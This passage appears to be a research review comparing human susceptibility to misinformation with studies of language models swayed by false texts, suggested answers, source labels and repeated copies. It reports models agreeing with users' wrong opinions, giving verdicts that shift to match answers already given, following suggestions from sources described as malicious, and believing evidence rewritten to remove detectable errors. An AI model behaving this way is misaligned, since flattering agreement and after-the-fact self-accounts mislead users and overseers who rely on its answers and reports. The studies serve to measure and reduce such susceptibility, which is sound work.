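In another experiment, Kawada and Kellis divided the model's state into the part that corresponds to words the model might output and the rest. They then replaced one or both parts with those from runs in which the model had not accepted the wrong number. Llama accepted the wrong number on 28 of 60 problems before any swap. It still accepted 28 when they replaced only the part linked to words, but none when they replaced only the rest or everything. Qwen3-8B accepted 25 before any swap, 25 after they replaced the part linked to words, 15 after they replaced the rest and 13 after they replaced everything.

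This clean separation depends on how the researchers divide the state. When they used a different method to identify the state's interpretable features in Llama, those features accounted for 75% of the effect of swapping the full state. The safer conclusion is that a model's account of its verdict can differ from what determines its answer.

Llama's stated verdicts on the wrong number also changed to match its answers. Before answering, it called the number correct on 58 of 60 problems, so in this experiment it wasn't overruling a rejection it had already stated. After answering normally, it called the number incorrect on 31 problems. When the full swap kept it from ever adopting the number, it called the number incorrect on all 60. If a developer asks a model afterwards whether a document was wrong, the reply may mostly reflect which answer the model gave.

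### What makes a false text convincing

In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) also measured detection and use separately, but with facts about the world. Their benchmark, MISBENCH, contains 431,113 questions and false passages in six styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and blogs. Some passages contradict a fact, some put the false claim in the future, and some change who or what a name refers to.

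Peng and colleagues first asked models to judge whether a passage was misinformation. On questions the models could answer without help, GPT-4o identified 91.4% of the passages that contradicted a single fact, Claude 3.5 Haiku 67.2% and Llama 3 8B 19.2%. In a separate test, the models read one false passage and then answered the question it concerned. This test also used only questions that the models had answered correctly before, and it counted only replies that gave either the original answer or the passage's answer. Every model kept its original answer in fewer than 20% of those replies.

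This seems to be the same gap between checking a text and using it that Kawada and Kellis found, but the detection scores are hard to interpret. They cover only false passages, so a model that tends to call passages false can score well even if it can't tell true from false. That may be why Qwen2.5-3B identified 73.5% of the passages that contradicted a single fact, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B identified only 14.2%. The question about misinformation also prompts the model to look for errors, which the ordinary question doesn't.

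Some questions required two facts, such as where a film's director was born. Most models detected false passages about these more often, perhaps because there was more to get wrong. Llama 3 8B detected an average of 31.1% across the three kinds of falsehood, compared with 23.1% for questions that required one fact. Ten of the twelve models had a higher average on the two-fact questions, but Qwen2.5-3B's average fell from 76.8% to 70.5%.

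Passages written in a formal style, as encyclopedia entries or scientific references, misled models more when the question required one fact, while news reports and confident language misled them more when it required two. Peng and colleagues report these differences only in rescaled charts, so their size is unclear. The formal passages shared longer strings of words with the questions, which might explain their stronger effect on one-fact questions. But they also shared more words with the two-fact questions, where they were less misleading, so overlap can't be the whole explanation.

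### Removing the errors that a model could notice

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing discrepancy detection itself in *The Facade of Truth*. They had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on genuine news articles and invent evidence for each one. In a second role, GPT-4.1 flagged anything in the evidence that clashed with widely known facts, and in a third, it rewrote the evidence to remove the clash. Other models then rated how far they believed each claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

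The first drafts had little effect and sometimes made models more sceptical. A single round of rewriting made a large difference. These are the average ratings for the subtlest false claims:

| Model | No evidence | First draft | After one rewrite | After three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen-turbo with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
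| Qwen-turbo without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

Ratings rose by an average of 93.0% across all the models tested. The scores are more informative than this percentage because the scale starts at 1, and GPT-5's rose from 1.94 to 3.91, a large increase. The evidence also changed GPT-5's practical advice on 29% of 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

These results fit the human account well, because the rewriting removed the discrepancies that a model might notice. But it may also have made the evidence more detailed and better written, which could have raised the ratings without changing what the model noticed.

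Stored knowledge still seems to have offered some protection. On blatantly false claims, GPT-5's rating after three rewrites was 2.86, just below the middle of the scale. We can't tell whether the evidence for subtler claims overrode stored knowledge, because Wan and colleagues didn't test whether the models knew the facts beforehand. Human experts judged 89.5% of the polished evidence credible, and credible evidence gives a reader who knows nothing else about a claim some reason to believe it more.

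### Wording that expresses belief or doubt

How a user words a false claim can change how persuasive it is. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, worded each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, such as "London might be the capital of France" and "Remember that London is the capital of France". They tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, but excluded two from the analysis because those models had stored too few of the true facts.

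For each sentence, a model answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false answer. Du and colleagues counted the model as following the sentence only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. They used only facts for which the model had answered both questions correctly without the sentence, so the result is an override rate that leaves out inconsistent replies.

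Six wordings ranked significantly higher than chance would predict: talking as if to a child, commands, formal language, appeals to an authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Four ranked significantly lower: counterfactuals ("If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany..."), reports of someone else's belief, expressions of uncertainty and questions. Du and colleagues report these results as rankings averaged over the models, so they don't show the size of each wording's effect in percentage points.

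Models therefore respond to some signs of doubt, and rightly give less weight to statements containing "might be" or "my brother believes". But sarcasm, as in "Oh sure, everyone knows London is the capital of France", had no significant effect in either direction. Suppositions ranked high, which is probably appropriate, because a model told to suppose that London is the capital should answer on that basis. Commands such as "Remember that..." may work similarly.

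One of the wordings, like the question about the moustache, presents the false claim as background, for example by asking whether the Queen cheered because London is the capital of France. In the models, this wording did not rank significantly higher or lower than chance. If models overlook errors, putting the error in a subordinate clause doesn't seem to be a major reason.

### Does longer reasoning help?

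Longer reasoning gives a model time to check the text, as slow reading does for people. In Kawada and Kellis's science tasks, models could write up to 4,096 tokens of working before answering, but ten of the twelve wrote a median of 33 or fewer.

Gemma-4-31B was the exception. It adopted the wrong answer 93% of the time when it had to reply briefly. When it could write out its working, the rate was 45% for the shortest third of its replies and 21% for the longest third. The model chose how much to write, so the difference between the thirds may partly reflect differences between the problems. This doesn't affect the drop from 93%, because the researchers decided whether to allow working. On some other problems, involving systems of equations, a conflict with the proposed answer set off long calculations that never finished.

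In Wan and colleagues' study, reasoning made things worse. After three rounds of rewriting, Qwen-turbo's ratings of the false claims were on average 23.1% higher with reasoning than without it. Reasoning did not raise the ratings in general, since they were slightly lower with reasoning when no evidence was given. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are influenced more by whether the evidence is coherent than by whether it is true, but they didn't test that explanation, and the comparison involves only one model.

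Reasoning probably helps when a model can reach the right answer without the text, and can do harm when the text is all it has to go on, which may be why the two results differ. An arithmetic or physics problem contains everything a model needs to work out the answer, so extra reasoning can expose the error. The invented news evidence had been through several rounds of editing to remove whatever a model could have caught, and a model that thinks about it for longer mostly finds more reasons to believe it. In the study by Xu and colleagues, where the models did know the answers, the Thinking version of Qwen3 30B lost less accuracy to misleading messages than the standard version.

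## Does it matter who the contradicting information comes from?

People take in fewer false details from a source with a motive to mislead them. Language models also respond to how a prompt describes a source, but much less than the description warrants. In a 2026 experiment, two small models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt described the source of that answer as never right.

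A source's credibility depends on whether it is likely to know the answer (expertise) and whether it would tell the truth (honesty). Social closeness is separate from credibility, because a friend's opinion may be awkward to contradict but is no more likely to be right than a stranger's.

### Biased, expert and drunk sources

Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory*, tested whether the source's perceived honesty matters. They showed 106 students six slides of a car accident, then gave them a questionnaire. For some students, it mentioned things that weren't in the slides, such as bushes on a street corner. One group's questionnaire named no author, while another's attributed the questions to the lawyer of the driver who caused the accident. Two days later, the students said whether they had seen each of four such things.

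In a second experiment, 111 high-school students read an eyewitness account with three false details, which came from either a bystander or the guilty driver. These are the average numbers of false details that people reported seeing:

| | No false details given | From a neutral or unnamed source | From a biased source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire (out of 4) | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Eyewitness account (out of 3) | 0.58 | 1.11 | 0.78 |

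The averages suggest that a biased source shrinks the effect, although Dodd and Bradshaw concluded that it cancels it. The lawyer's questions produced about a fifth of the increase that the unattributed questions did (0.11 against 0.51), and the driver's account produced nearly two-fifths (0.20 against 0.53). Neither increase was statistically significant, but the groups had only 32 to 38 people each.

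The second experiment is the better test of whether the source's apparent honesty matters. In the first, students could have doubted the lawyer's knowledge as well as the motive, because the lawyer hadn't seen the accident. The lawyer's form also included an instruction to consider the source of the questions, which amounts to a warning. In the second, the driver had seen the accident, and the driver's form had no such instruction.

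Expertise can make a witness more influential. In *The Effect of Expertise on Memory Conformity*, Williamson, Weber and Robertson (2013) had participants discuss an event with a confederate who was supposedly a former policeman or a former electrician. Participants adopted more errors from the policeman. In *Intelligence, Authority, and Blame Conformity* (2020), people were also more likely to blame the wrong person for a crime when a supposed police officer or PhD student had suggested that person.

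Williamson and colleagues found that participants rated the policeman as a more credible eyewitness, but this rating didn't predict who adopted his errors. Adoption depended on how accurate participants thought the other witness's memory was compared with their own, and the man's former job didn't affect that judgment.

A study of a drunk witness found a similar gap between how people judge a source and how they use its information. Bartlett, Gawrylowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Would you believe an intoxicated witness?*, showed 281 people a video of a scuffle outside a pub. In one version, a woman who witnesses the scuffle has been drinking wine, and she stumbles and slurs her words. In the other, she drinks orange juice. Participants then read her statement to the police, which contained zero, two or four errors.

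Participants rated the drunk witness as less credible than the sober one (1.72 versus 2.09 on a three-point scale), but they were no less likely to repeat her errors. The correlation between whether the witness was drunk and the false details participants reported was −0.007.

People who found the witness more credible repeated more of her errors, whether she was drunk or sober. Participants rated her after the memory test, so this doesn't show that credibility caused the errors. Someone who had already absorbed her false details might have rated her higher because her statement matched their own memory. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect of drunkenness through credibility. The researchers calculated that it had an 18% chance of detecting one.

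A source's low credibility sometimes protects people from misinformation. In *Blame Conformity*, participants rated an elderly witness as less credible than a young one and followed her less, although the two witnesses gave similar statements. The paper also distinguishes people who adopt an error because they want to be right from people who adopt it knowingly because they want to be liked. Social closeness presumably works through the desire to be liked. That desire can't explain the drunk witness's influence, because the people who read her statement took part online and never met her.

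### False claims written as tweets and as research papers

In an early study, language models made more errors when false information seemed to come from a more credible source. In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) presented false claims, such as that water is highly toxic, as Twitter posts, blog posts, news reports and research papers, then asked 180 questions about the claims and their implications. The accuracy of ChatGPT, Vicuna and Alpaca fell at every step from the Twitter posts to the research papers.

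The order is suggestive, but a single model would rank the four styles this way by chance one time in 24. More importantly, a research paper and a tweet differ in more than their source. A longer, more formal text can include more invented evidence, and Xie and colleagues found that a detailed passage persuades models far better than a bare claim. The results could therefore reflect the content of the texts as much as their apparent source.

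Bian and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the source when they attributed opinions on debate topics to "your best friend", "a stranger" or "your enemy". The enemy's opinions had less influence on ChatGPT and Vicuna. But an enemy may be dishonest as well as socially distant, so the result doesn't separate the effect of closeness from that of honesty.

### A professor, a friend and a dog

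In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) varied only the source of a suggested answer. They added a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C). What do you think?" to four-option questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam-style questions. Other versions replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog".

They tested three small models that reason before answering: Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, they chose 800 questions and one option per question to suggest, right or wrong, picked so that the model's original probabilities for the options were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. To estimate the probabilities, they ran each question 500 times with each suggestion and 500 times without one (200 times for SmolLM3), and counted the answers. The results measure movement towards any suggested answer, so they aren't override rates.

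All three models moved towards the dog's choice. While reasoning about one question, Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." On average, the dog raised the log-odds of the suggested option by 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma. The professor raised them by 3.86 and 3.42, so expertise added to a suggestion's influence. Friendship did not, since the friend had almost exactly the same effect as the dog in all three models.

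To see what such a shift means, suppose that a model originally gives an option a probability of 30%. The odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, and the log-odds are −0.85. A shift of 2 raises the log-odds to 1.15, which multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.4 to give 3.17. The new probability is 3.17/4.17, or about 76%. The same shift has different effects on other starting probabilities:

| Original probability | After a shift of 2 | Gain in percentage points |
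|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 23 |
| 10% | 45% | 35 |
| 30% | 76% | 46 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 |

Guo and colleagues found that a suggestion shifted the model's log-odds for the suggested option by nearly the same average amount whether that option started at 10% or at 90%. They fitted a line relating the log-odds with the suggestion to the log-odds without it. Its slope was between 0.92 and 1.09 for every model and source, where 1 means a constant shift. The model looks much easier to sway when it is undecided if the shift is measured in percentage points instead.

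They chose the 10% to 90% range after looking at the data. The measured shift drops near 100%, at least partly because a model that already picks an option 499 times out of 500 has almost no room to pick it more often.

A suggestion also left the relative probabilities of the other three options roughly unchanged. If a model originally gave A twice the probability of B, and the professor suggested C, then A stayed about twice as likely as B while both lost probability to C. Guo and colleagues could therefore describe most of the change in a model's answers with one number per question and source, the adjustment to the suggested option. This adjustment alone removed at least 95% of the average gap between the original and final answer probabilities, on a standard measure of distance between sets of probabilities.

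The average shift is constant, but the shift varies between questions. For the dog's suggestions, its standard deviation across questions was about 1.2 in Qwen and 1.4 in Gemma, including some sampling noise. The question can therefore matter about as much as whether the dog or the professor makes the suggestion. Some answers are easier to shift than others, regardless of the source. The questions on which the dog had a large effect were mostly those on which the friend did too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89, and the dog's effect also correlated with the professor's at 0.75 to 0.83.

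A model might defer to a suggestion regardless of its source because training rewarded it for agreeing. Suppose a developer gives a reward R whenever the model picks the suggested option, and applies a penalty with weight β for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The model then scores highest by adding R/β to that option's log-odds on every question, however reliable the source is.

Guo and colleagues tried this on a very small model with invented questions and two sources, one of which carried no information. They used a reward of 1 and a weight of 0.6, so the ideal addition to the shift was 1/0.6 = 1.67. After training, the model followed the uninformative source substantially and the informative one more. The shift didn't grow by exactly 1.67, because training also changed the model's answers to questions without a suggestion.

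This shows that such a reward can teach a model to follow a useless source, but not that Qwen or Gemma learned to do so this way. Guo and colleagues also chose which stage of training to analyse because its curves resembled those of the real models, so the resemblance isn't independent evidence.

### How much a source of known accuracy should count

A professor's opinion deserves some weight, but nobody can say exactly how much. Guo and colleagues therefore also described a source with a stated accuracy. In the prompt, they told the model that an independent predictor is correct with probability r and otherwise picks at random among the three wrong options, and then gave the predictor's choice.

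Bayes' rule gives the right response. If the named option is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If it is wrong, the predictor has to make a mistake and also land on this particular wrong option out of three, which has probability (1−r)/3. The log of the ratio between the two is the shift that an ideal reasoner would make:

shift = log[r / ((1−r)/3)] = log(3r/(1−r))

At r = 25%, the predictor does no better than guessing, the ratio is 0.75/0.75 = 1, and the shift is 0. At 95%, the ratio is 2.85/0.05 = 57 and the shift is 4.04. At 5%, the ratio is 0.15/0.95 = 0.16 and the shift is −1.85, because a predictor that is nearly always wrong gives evidence against whatever it names. Guo and colleagues tested nine stated accuracies on 200 questions for each of two models, including these:

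| Stated accuracy | Ideal shift | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rule the option out | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |

As the predictor's accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the ideal shift rises by 5.89. Qwen's shift rose by 1.46 and Gemma's by only 0.40, so Gemma's response hardly depended on the predictor's accuracy. Qwen responded almost exactly as it should to the 95% predictor, so its main failure was following bad predictors nearly as readily. Gemma also gave too little weight to good predictors.

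If a reasoner gives an option a 30% probability and then learns that a predictor that is right 5% of the time chose it, the reasoner should lower that probability to about 6%. Qwen's average shift would raise it to 84%, and Gemma's would raise it to 66%.

The formula also works in reverse, so a shift of s is appropriate for a source with an accuracy of eˢ/(eˢ + 3). Qwen's shifts would be appropriate if, on four-option questions, the dog were right about 79% of the time and the professor 94% of the time. Gemma's figures were 73% and 91%.

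Following the dog is partly defensible, because a user who mentions its choice may be jokingly passing on their own hunch, which could be worth something. That defence is much weaker for the predictor, because the prompt describes exactly how often it is right and how it makes mistakes. A model might still doubt the description, but doubt about a 0% figure would hardly justify shifts of 1.7 and 2.0.

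The models evidently handle a plain denial better than a statistic that implies one. When the professor thought the answer was *not* a given option, that option's log-odds fell, as they should, by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

Describing the source as dishonest reduced the models' shift toward the suggested option much more than describing it as inaccurate did, but didn't reverse the shift. When Guo and colleagues attributed the suggestion to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift was still +0.44 in both models, about a fifth of the dog's effect and enough to take an option from 30% to 40%. The ideal response is to move away from the option, since someone trying to mislead would presumably name a wrong one. Responses varied widely between questions, and on some the models moved away. In some of the reasoning the researchers read, the models rejected the suggestion because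 of the malicious intent, while in other cases they treated it as an instruction.

These results come from models with only 2 to 4 billion parameters, because sampling hundreds of full answers per question takes a lot of compute. It isn't known whether much larger models respond better to stated accuracy.

### Conflicting results on stated expertise

Two other studies had conflicting results on whether a model gives more weight to a source described as an expert. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found that it does. They tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions, adding a line saying that a person of a given rank "thinks the answer is" a particular option. The medical ranks ran from first-year student to board-certified physician.

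The clearest case is a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, which got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right without a suggestion. These are the changes in its accuracy:

| Who made the suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −1.9 points | −12.7 points |
| Third-year student | −3.3 points | −4.9 points |
| Chief resident | −9.3 points | +11.6 points |
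| Board-certified physician | −35.6 points | +38.1 points |

A wrong suggestion from a physician left the model with only 18.7% correct, and the model also became more certain of its answers. The table contains an oddity, too. A first-year student's correct suggestion made the model *less* accurate, as if being a beginner counted against the answer. (The text of the paper describes this change as near zero.)

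Some models followed the ranks less closely. On the mathematics questions, wrong suggestions raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 14B, whoever made them. Several models were already close to guessing on those questions, so there was little knowledge to override. The experiment also can't support Mammen and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models remain susceptible despite their long reasoning, because the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, without letting any model reason first.

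Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that a user's claimed expertise had almost no effect on how often models agreed with the user's wrong opinion. When the user stated a wrong opinion on an MMLU question, seven models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. In some versions, the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced practitioner. No model's agreement rate changed by more than 4.4 percentage points between these versions.

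Both groups tested a version of Mistral 7B, so the choice of models doesn't explain the conflict. In the study by Mammen and colleagues, the model's score on one medical test fell by 22.7 points when wrong suggestions came from a third-year student and by 33.9 points when they came from a chief resident.

A likelier explanation is that Wang's users described themselves, while Mammen's experts were other people. Expertise also mattered in the professor and dog experiment, where the source was again someone other than the user. A model may have learned to agree with users whatever their qualifications. Wang and colleagues found some support for this: when they attributed the opinion to someone else ("they believe" instead of "I believe"), agreement fell by an average of 13.6 percentage points.

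The two groups also examined the models' internal states and reached opposite conclusions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues found that the internal states for beginners, intermediates and experts largely overlapped, and concluded that the model doesn't represent a user's expertise. Mammen and colleagues compared the internal states for answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without labels. Subtracting the difference from a model's internal states made it less likely to follow a mistaken expert. Both groups could be right, since a model can represent an expert style of writing without representing a user's claim to be an expert.

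Kawada and Kellis gave nine models the same wrong number, introduced with either "my calculator showed" or "I believe the answer is". All nine accepted the number more often when it was attributed to a calculator, with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. No calculator was involved in either case, so anyone who can write to the model can make a wrong answer more persuasive by saying it came from a calculator, even without a title.

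### Does the original preference keep its full weight?

A slope near 1 in the professor and dog experiment means that the models kept almost all of their original preference and added the suggestion to it. Their prior weight was about one, the same as an ideal reasoner's. This result conflicts with *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, which found weights of 0.20 to 0.65.

In log-odds, 10% and 90% are 4.39 apart. A prior weight of 0.4 would shrink that gap to 1.76, so a suggestion would have to move an option that starts at 90% by about 2.6 less than one that starts at 10%. Guo and colleagues estimated differences between −0.37 and +0.42, a discrepancy too large to be noise.

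Guo's suggestions were opinions about exam questions, while Kawada and Kellis mostly gave the models the result of an arithmetic calculation. In their separate analyses, the prior weight was 0.00 to 0.44 when the number came from a tool and 0.30 to 0.85 when it came from a user, and it was lower for the tool in every model. An opinion passed on by a user is closer to the second case, so the difference in source may explain some of the conflict between the studies. But the user's exact wording hardly changed the weight, and even the highest weight was below one.

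The two studies also differ in that Kawada and Kellis proposed several wrong answers to the same problem, while Guo and colleagues compared options from different questions. Comparing across questions can hide a discount. Suppose that one option starts at log-odds of −1 and an option from another question starts at +1. With a weight of 0.4 on these starting values, the gap of 2 should shrink to 0.8. But if the model is more easily swayed on the second question, and the same source raises that option by an extra 1.2, the gap is 2 again and the weight looks like 1.

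This probably isn't the main explanation. A weight of 0.4 should flatten the preferences among the three options in each question that nobody suggested, turning odds of 3 to 1 into about 1.6 to 1. In Guo's data, those odds became between 2.6 and 3.6 to 1, depending on the model and source.

The remaining possible explanation is how the researchers measured the model's answers. Kawada and Kellis measured the probability of each answer when the model had to give one, without letting it reason first. Guo and colleagues let the model reason and then counted its final answers. A model that reasons after reading the suggestion may return to its original preference, which would restore the weight. This is plausible but untested, since the two studies also differed in their models, tasks and evidence.

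The answer matters most for facts that a model has learned well, because a discount reduces a strong preference more than a weak one. A direct test would be to give the same models the same suggestions and measure their probabilities before and after they reason.

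## When texts disagree, does repetition outweigh credibility?

Repetition outweighed credibility in the clearest test on language models. Thirteen open models favoured a government agency's answer over an anonymous social media user's, but switched to the user's answer when the prompt contained the user's text twice. People are also more likely to adopt a false detail after encountering it several times, and whether the repetitions come from one witness or three seems to make little difference.

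Repetition alone should count for very little. Suppose a witness choosing between two answers is right 80% of the time, so their word shifts the odds by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Someone who is 90% sure of the original answer (odds of 9 to 1) should drop to odds of 9 to 4, or 69%, when one such witness disagrees. If three witnesses disagree independently, they shift the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and confidence should drop to 12%. If one witness says the same thing three times, confidence should stay at about 69%, because the repeats contain no new observation.

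### One witness or three

Repetition makes statements seem truer to people, as it did with the false claim about saris. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. One explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Another is that people remember coming across the claim but not where, and assume it came from an independent source.

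Earlier studies had found that witnesses conform more to several co-witnesses than to one. But each extra co-witness also repeated the false detail, so either the number of people or the number of repetitions could have caused the effect. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase...*, following a 2012 experiment by Foster and colleagues.

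In the first experiment, 267 students watched 20 minutes of a television drama about a bank robbery, worked on Sudoku puzzles and read three interview transcripts. The transcripts contained six false details, such as calling the bank "City Towers" instead of "City Central". Each false detail appeared in either one transcript or all three. A handwritten code on each cover page showed whether the transcripts came from one witness or three. After a short picture puzzle, the students chose between the true and false versions of each detail.

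A code on a cover page is easy to overlook, so the second experiment, with 268 participants, replaced the transcripts with videos. Three actresses with different hair, voices and mannerisms played the witnesses. These are the shares of correct answers about the falsified details:

| | Detail given once | Detail given three times | One witness | Three witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 56% | 46% | 49% | 52% |
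| Videos | 61% | 54% | 58% | 57% |

Repetition lowered accuracy in both experiments, and the number of witnesses made no significant difference in either. But when O'Donnell and colleagues spread the unrepeated details over all three videos, accuracy was 57%, not significantly different from the 54% after repetition. They attributed the lack of a significant difference to sampling error.

They also pooled 19 results on repetition from 12 studies and found an average effect of 0.38 standard deviations. The average effect of the number of witnesses, over eight results, was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.15. That seems to rule out a large effect, but all eight results come from these experiments and Foster's. In many of them, only one of the three witnesses mentioned the false detail, while the other two said nothing about it. The most important comparison, between three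 witnesses who agree and one who repeats the claim, had only about 45 people per group in each new experiment.

The type of test may matter too. Mitchell and Zaragoza gave people the same false suggestions three times, and people made more source errors when the suggestions came in print, audio and video than when they came in one medium. Their test was about where each detail came from, whereas O'Donnell's and Foster's tests were only about which version was right.

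### A government agency against a social media user

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on texts that contradict each other. Every question concerned an invented person, place or organisation, so the models could not rely on stored knowledge. In one example, two tables about a business owner called Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, and the model has to choose between the two dates.

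Schuster and colleagues attributed the tables to four kinds of invented sources: government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. They first recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer when neither table had a source, then added the sources and recorded the change. Suppose a model gives one date a probability of 55% without sources, and 70% when a civil registry supports that date and a social media user supports the other. The registry's advantage is then 15 percentage points. Many models tend to pick a table based on its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

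All 13 models ranked the four kinds of source consistently, in that none preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Overall, governments ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. That preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article numbers, so the models weren't just responding to large numbers.

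Most models chose an answer even when they could reply that the question had none. Of the 13, only Qwen2.5 14B and 32B gave that option more than half of the probability in either version of the test, with or without sources. When asked directly which source was more credible, models usually showed a stronger version of the preference in their answers, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they preferred the other source. People's ratings of the drunk witness were also an unreliable guide to whether they would repeat her errors.

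### A second user or a second copy

When two users agree against one government agency, a model could be following the majority or just the text that appears more often. Schuster and colleagues separated these explanations with three versions of the conflict. In one, two different users each had their own copy of the table. In another, both usernames appeared above a single table. In the last, one user's table appeared twice. The figures are the average change in the models' preference, in percentage points, compared with one user's table against one agency's:

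| | Table appears once | Table appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 0 (baseline) | 30.0 |
| Two users | 6.2 | 33.9 |

All the models favored social media over the government when the social media table appeared twice, whether it came from one user or two. When one table appeared under both usernames, they still favored the government. Adding a second user changed the results by about 6 points with one table and 4 with two, while adding a second copy changed them by about 28 to 30. These differences are approximate because the figures are averages of absolute changes. A second username in a heading is easy to miss, like the codes on the cover pages, and no version of this experiment made the users as distinct as the three actresses.

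Credibility still had some influence. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source, so the government label must have weakened that effect somewhat.

Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess each source's credibility and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

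Fine-tuning worked better on the one model the researchers tried, Gemma 3 4B. They trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. The training used only newspapers and named individuals as sources, and the test used governments and social media users. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 and raised the preference for the government from 3.4 points to 9.1. In the original model, one extra copy had moved the answers about ten times as far as the difference between a government agency and an anonymous social media user.

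The training also brought the model's response to two users with separate tables closer to its response to two users sharing one, so the model may now give less weight to some real agreement as well as to copies. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their simple setting. In a real collection, though, two texts may overlap only partly, and the copy a system keeps determines which source reaches the model.

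### Copies, rewordings and separate outlets

Several agreeing news reports are often copies of one. In a sample of 200,000 articles, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, traced 18.9% to a near-identical text at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. They then gave four models false claims about invented people, accompanied by reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. No model accepted more than 1% of the claims without a report. With reports, they accepted these shares:

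| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% |

In Metales's study, the number of sources strongly affected two of the models. Three copies from one outlet made Llama no more likely to accept a claim, but it accepted most claims when the copies carried three different names. Schuster and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B and found that it followed a single user's repeated table, so a difference between models can't explain the conflicting results. But the tasks differed. Schuster's models had to choose between two rival answers, whereas Metales's could reject a claim that nothing contradicted. A model that can reject a claim may treat three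 copies from one outlet as a reason for doubt, but nobody has tested this.

More copies weren't always more persuasive. With ten copies from ten outlets, acceptance fell to 44% in Llama and 50% in phi4. Some of phi4's drop came from replies that ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but its acceptance was still only 61% with those replies excluded. O'Donnell and colleagues note that nobody knows whether many repetitions backfire in people, because most studies stop at three.

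Metales and colleagues also told the models that the three copies were reprints of one wire story. This had no significant effect on Llama or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and stopped accepting the claims entirely. One wire story should count as much as one report, and the model had accepted 64% of single reports. It also rejected true claims that carried the same note. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) likewise reports that an instruction can reduce the weight a model gives to evidence that isn't a copy.

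A model that knows texts share an origin may still fail to use that knowledge. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models medical papers, some of which came from the same clinical trial. The models gave too much credit to papers from one trial, even when they could recognise the connection. The models that adopted puzzle solutions they could reject had a similar problem.

Part of what looks like a preference for repetition may be a preference for whichever side has more separate items, even when no text is repeated. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) presented four different 40-word extracts from one document either as a single search result or as four, with the same words in the same order. Splitting them raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points in four small models. Much of that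 may have come from the additional labels and separators, because the gain was only 0.6 to 13.3 points when both versions had the same number of slots and the same length. In another test, which used four differently worded texts from one advertising campaign, splitting helped the campaign in three models and hurt it in Mistral 7B.

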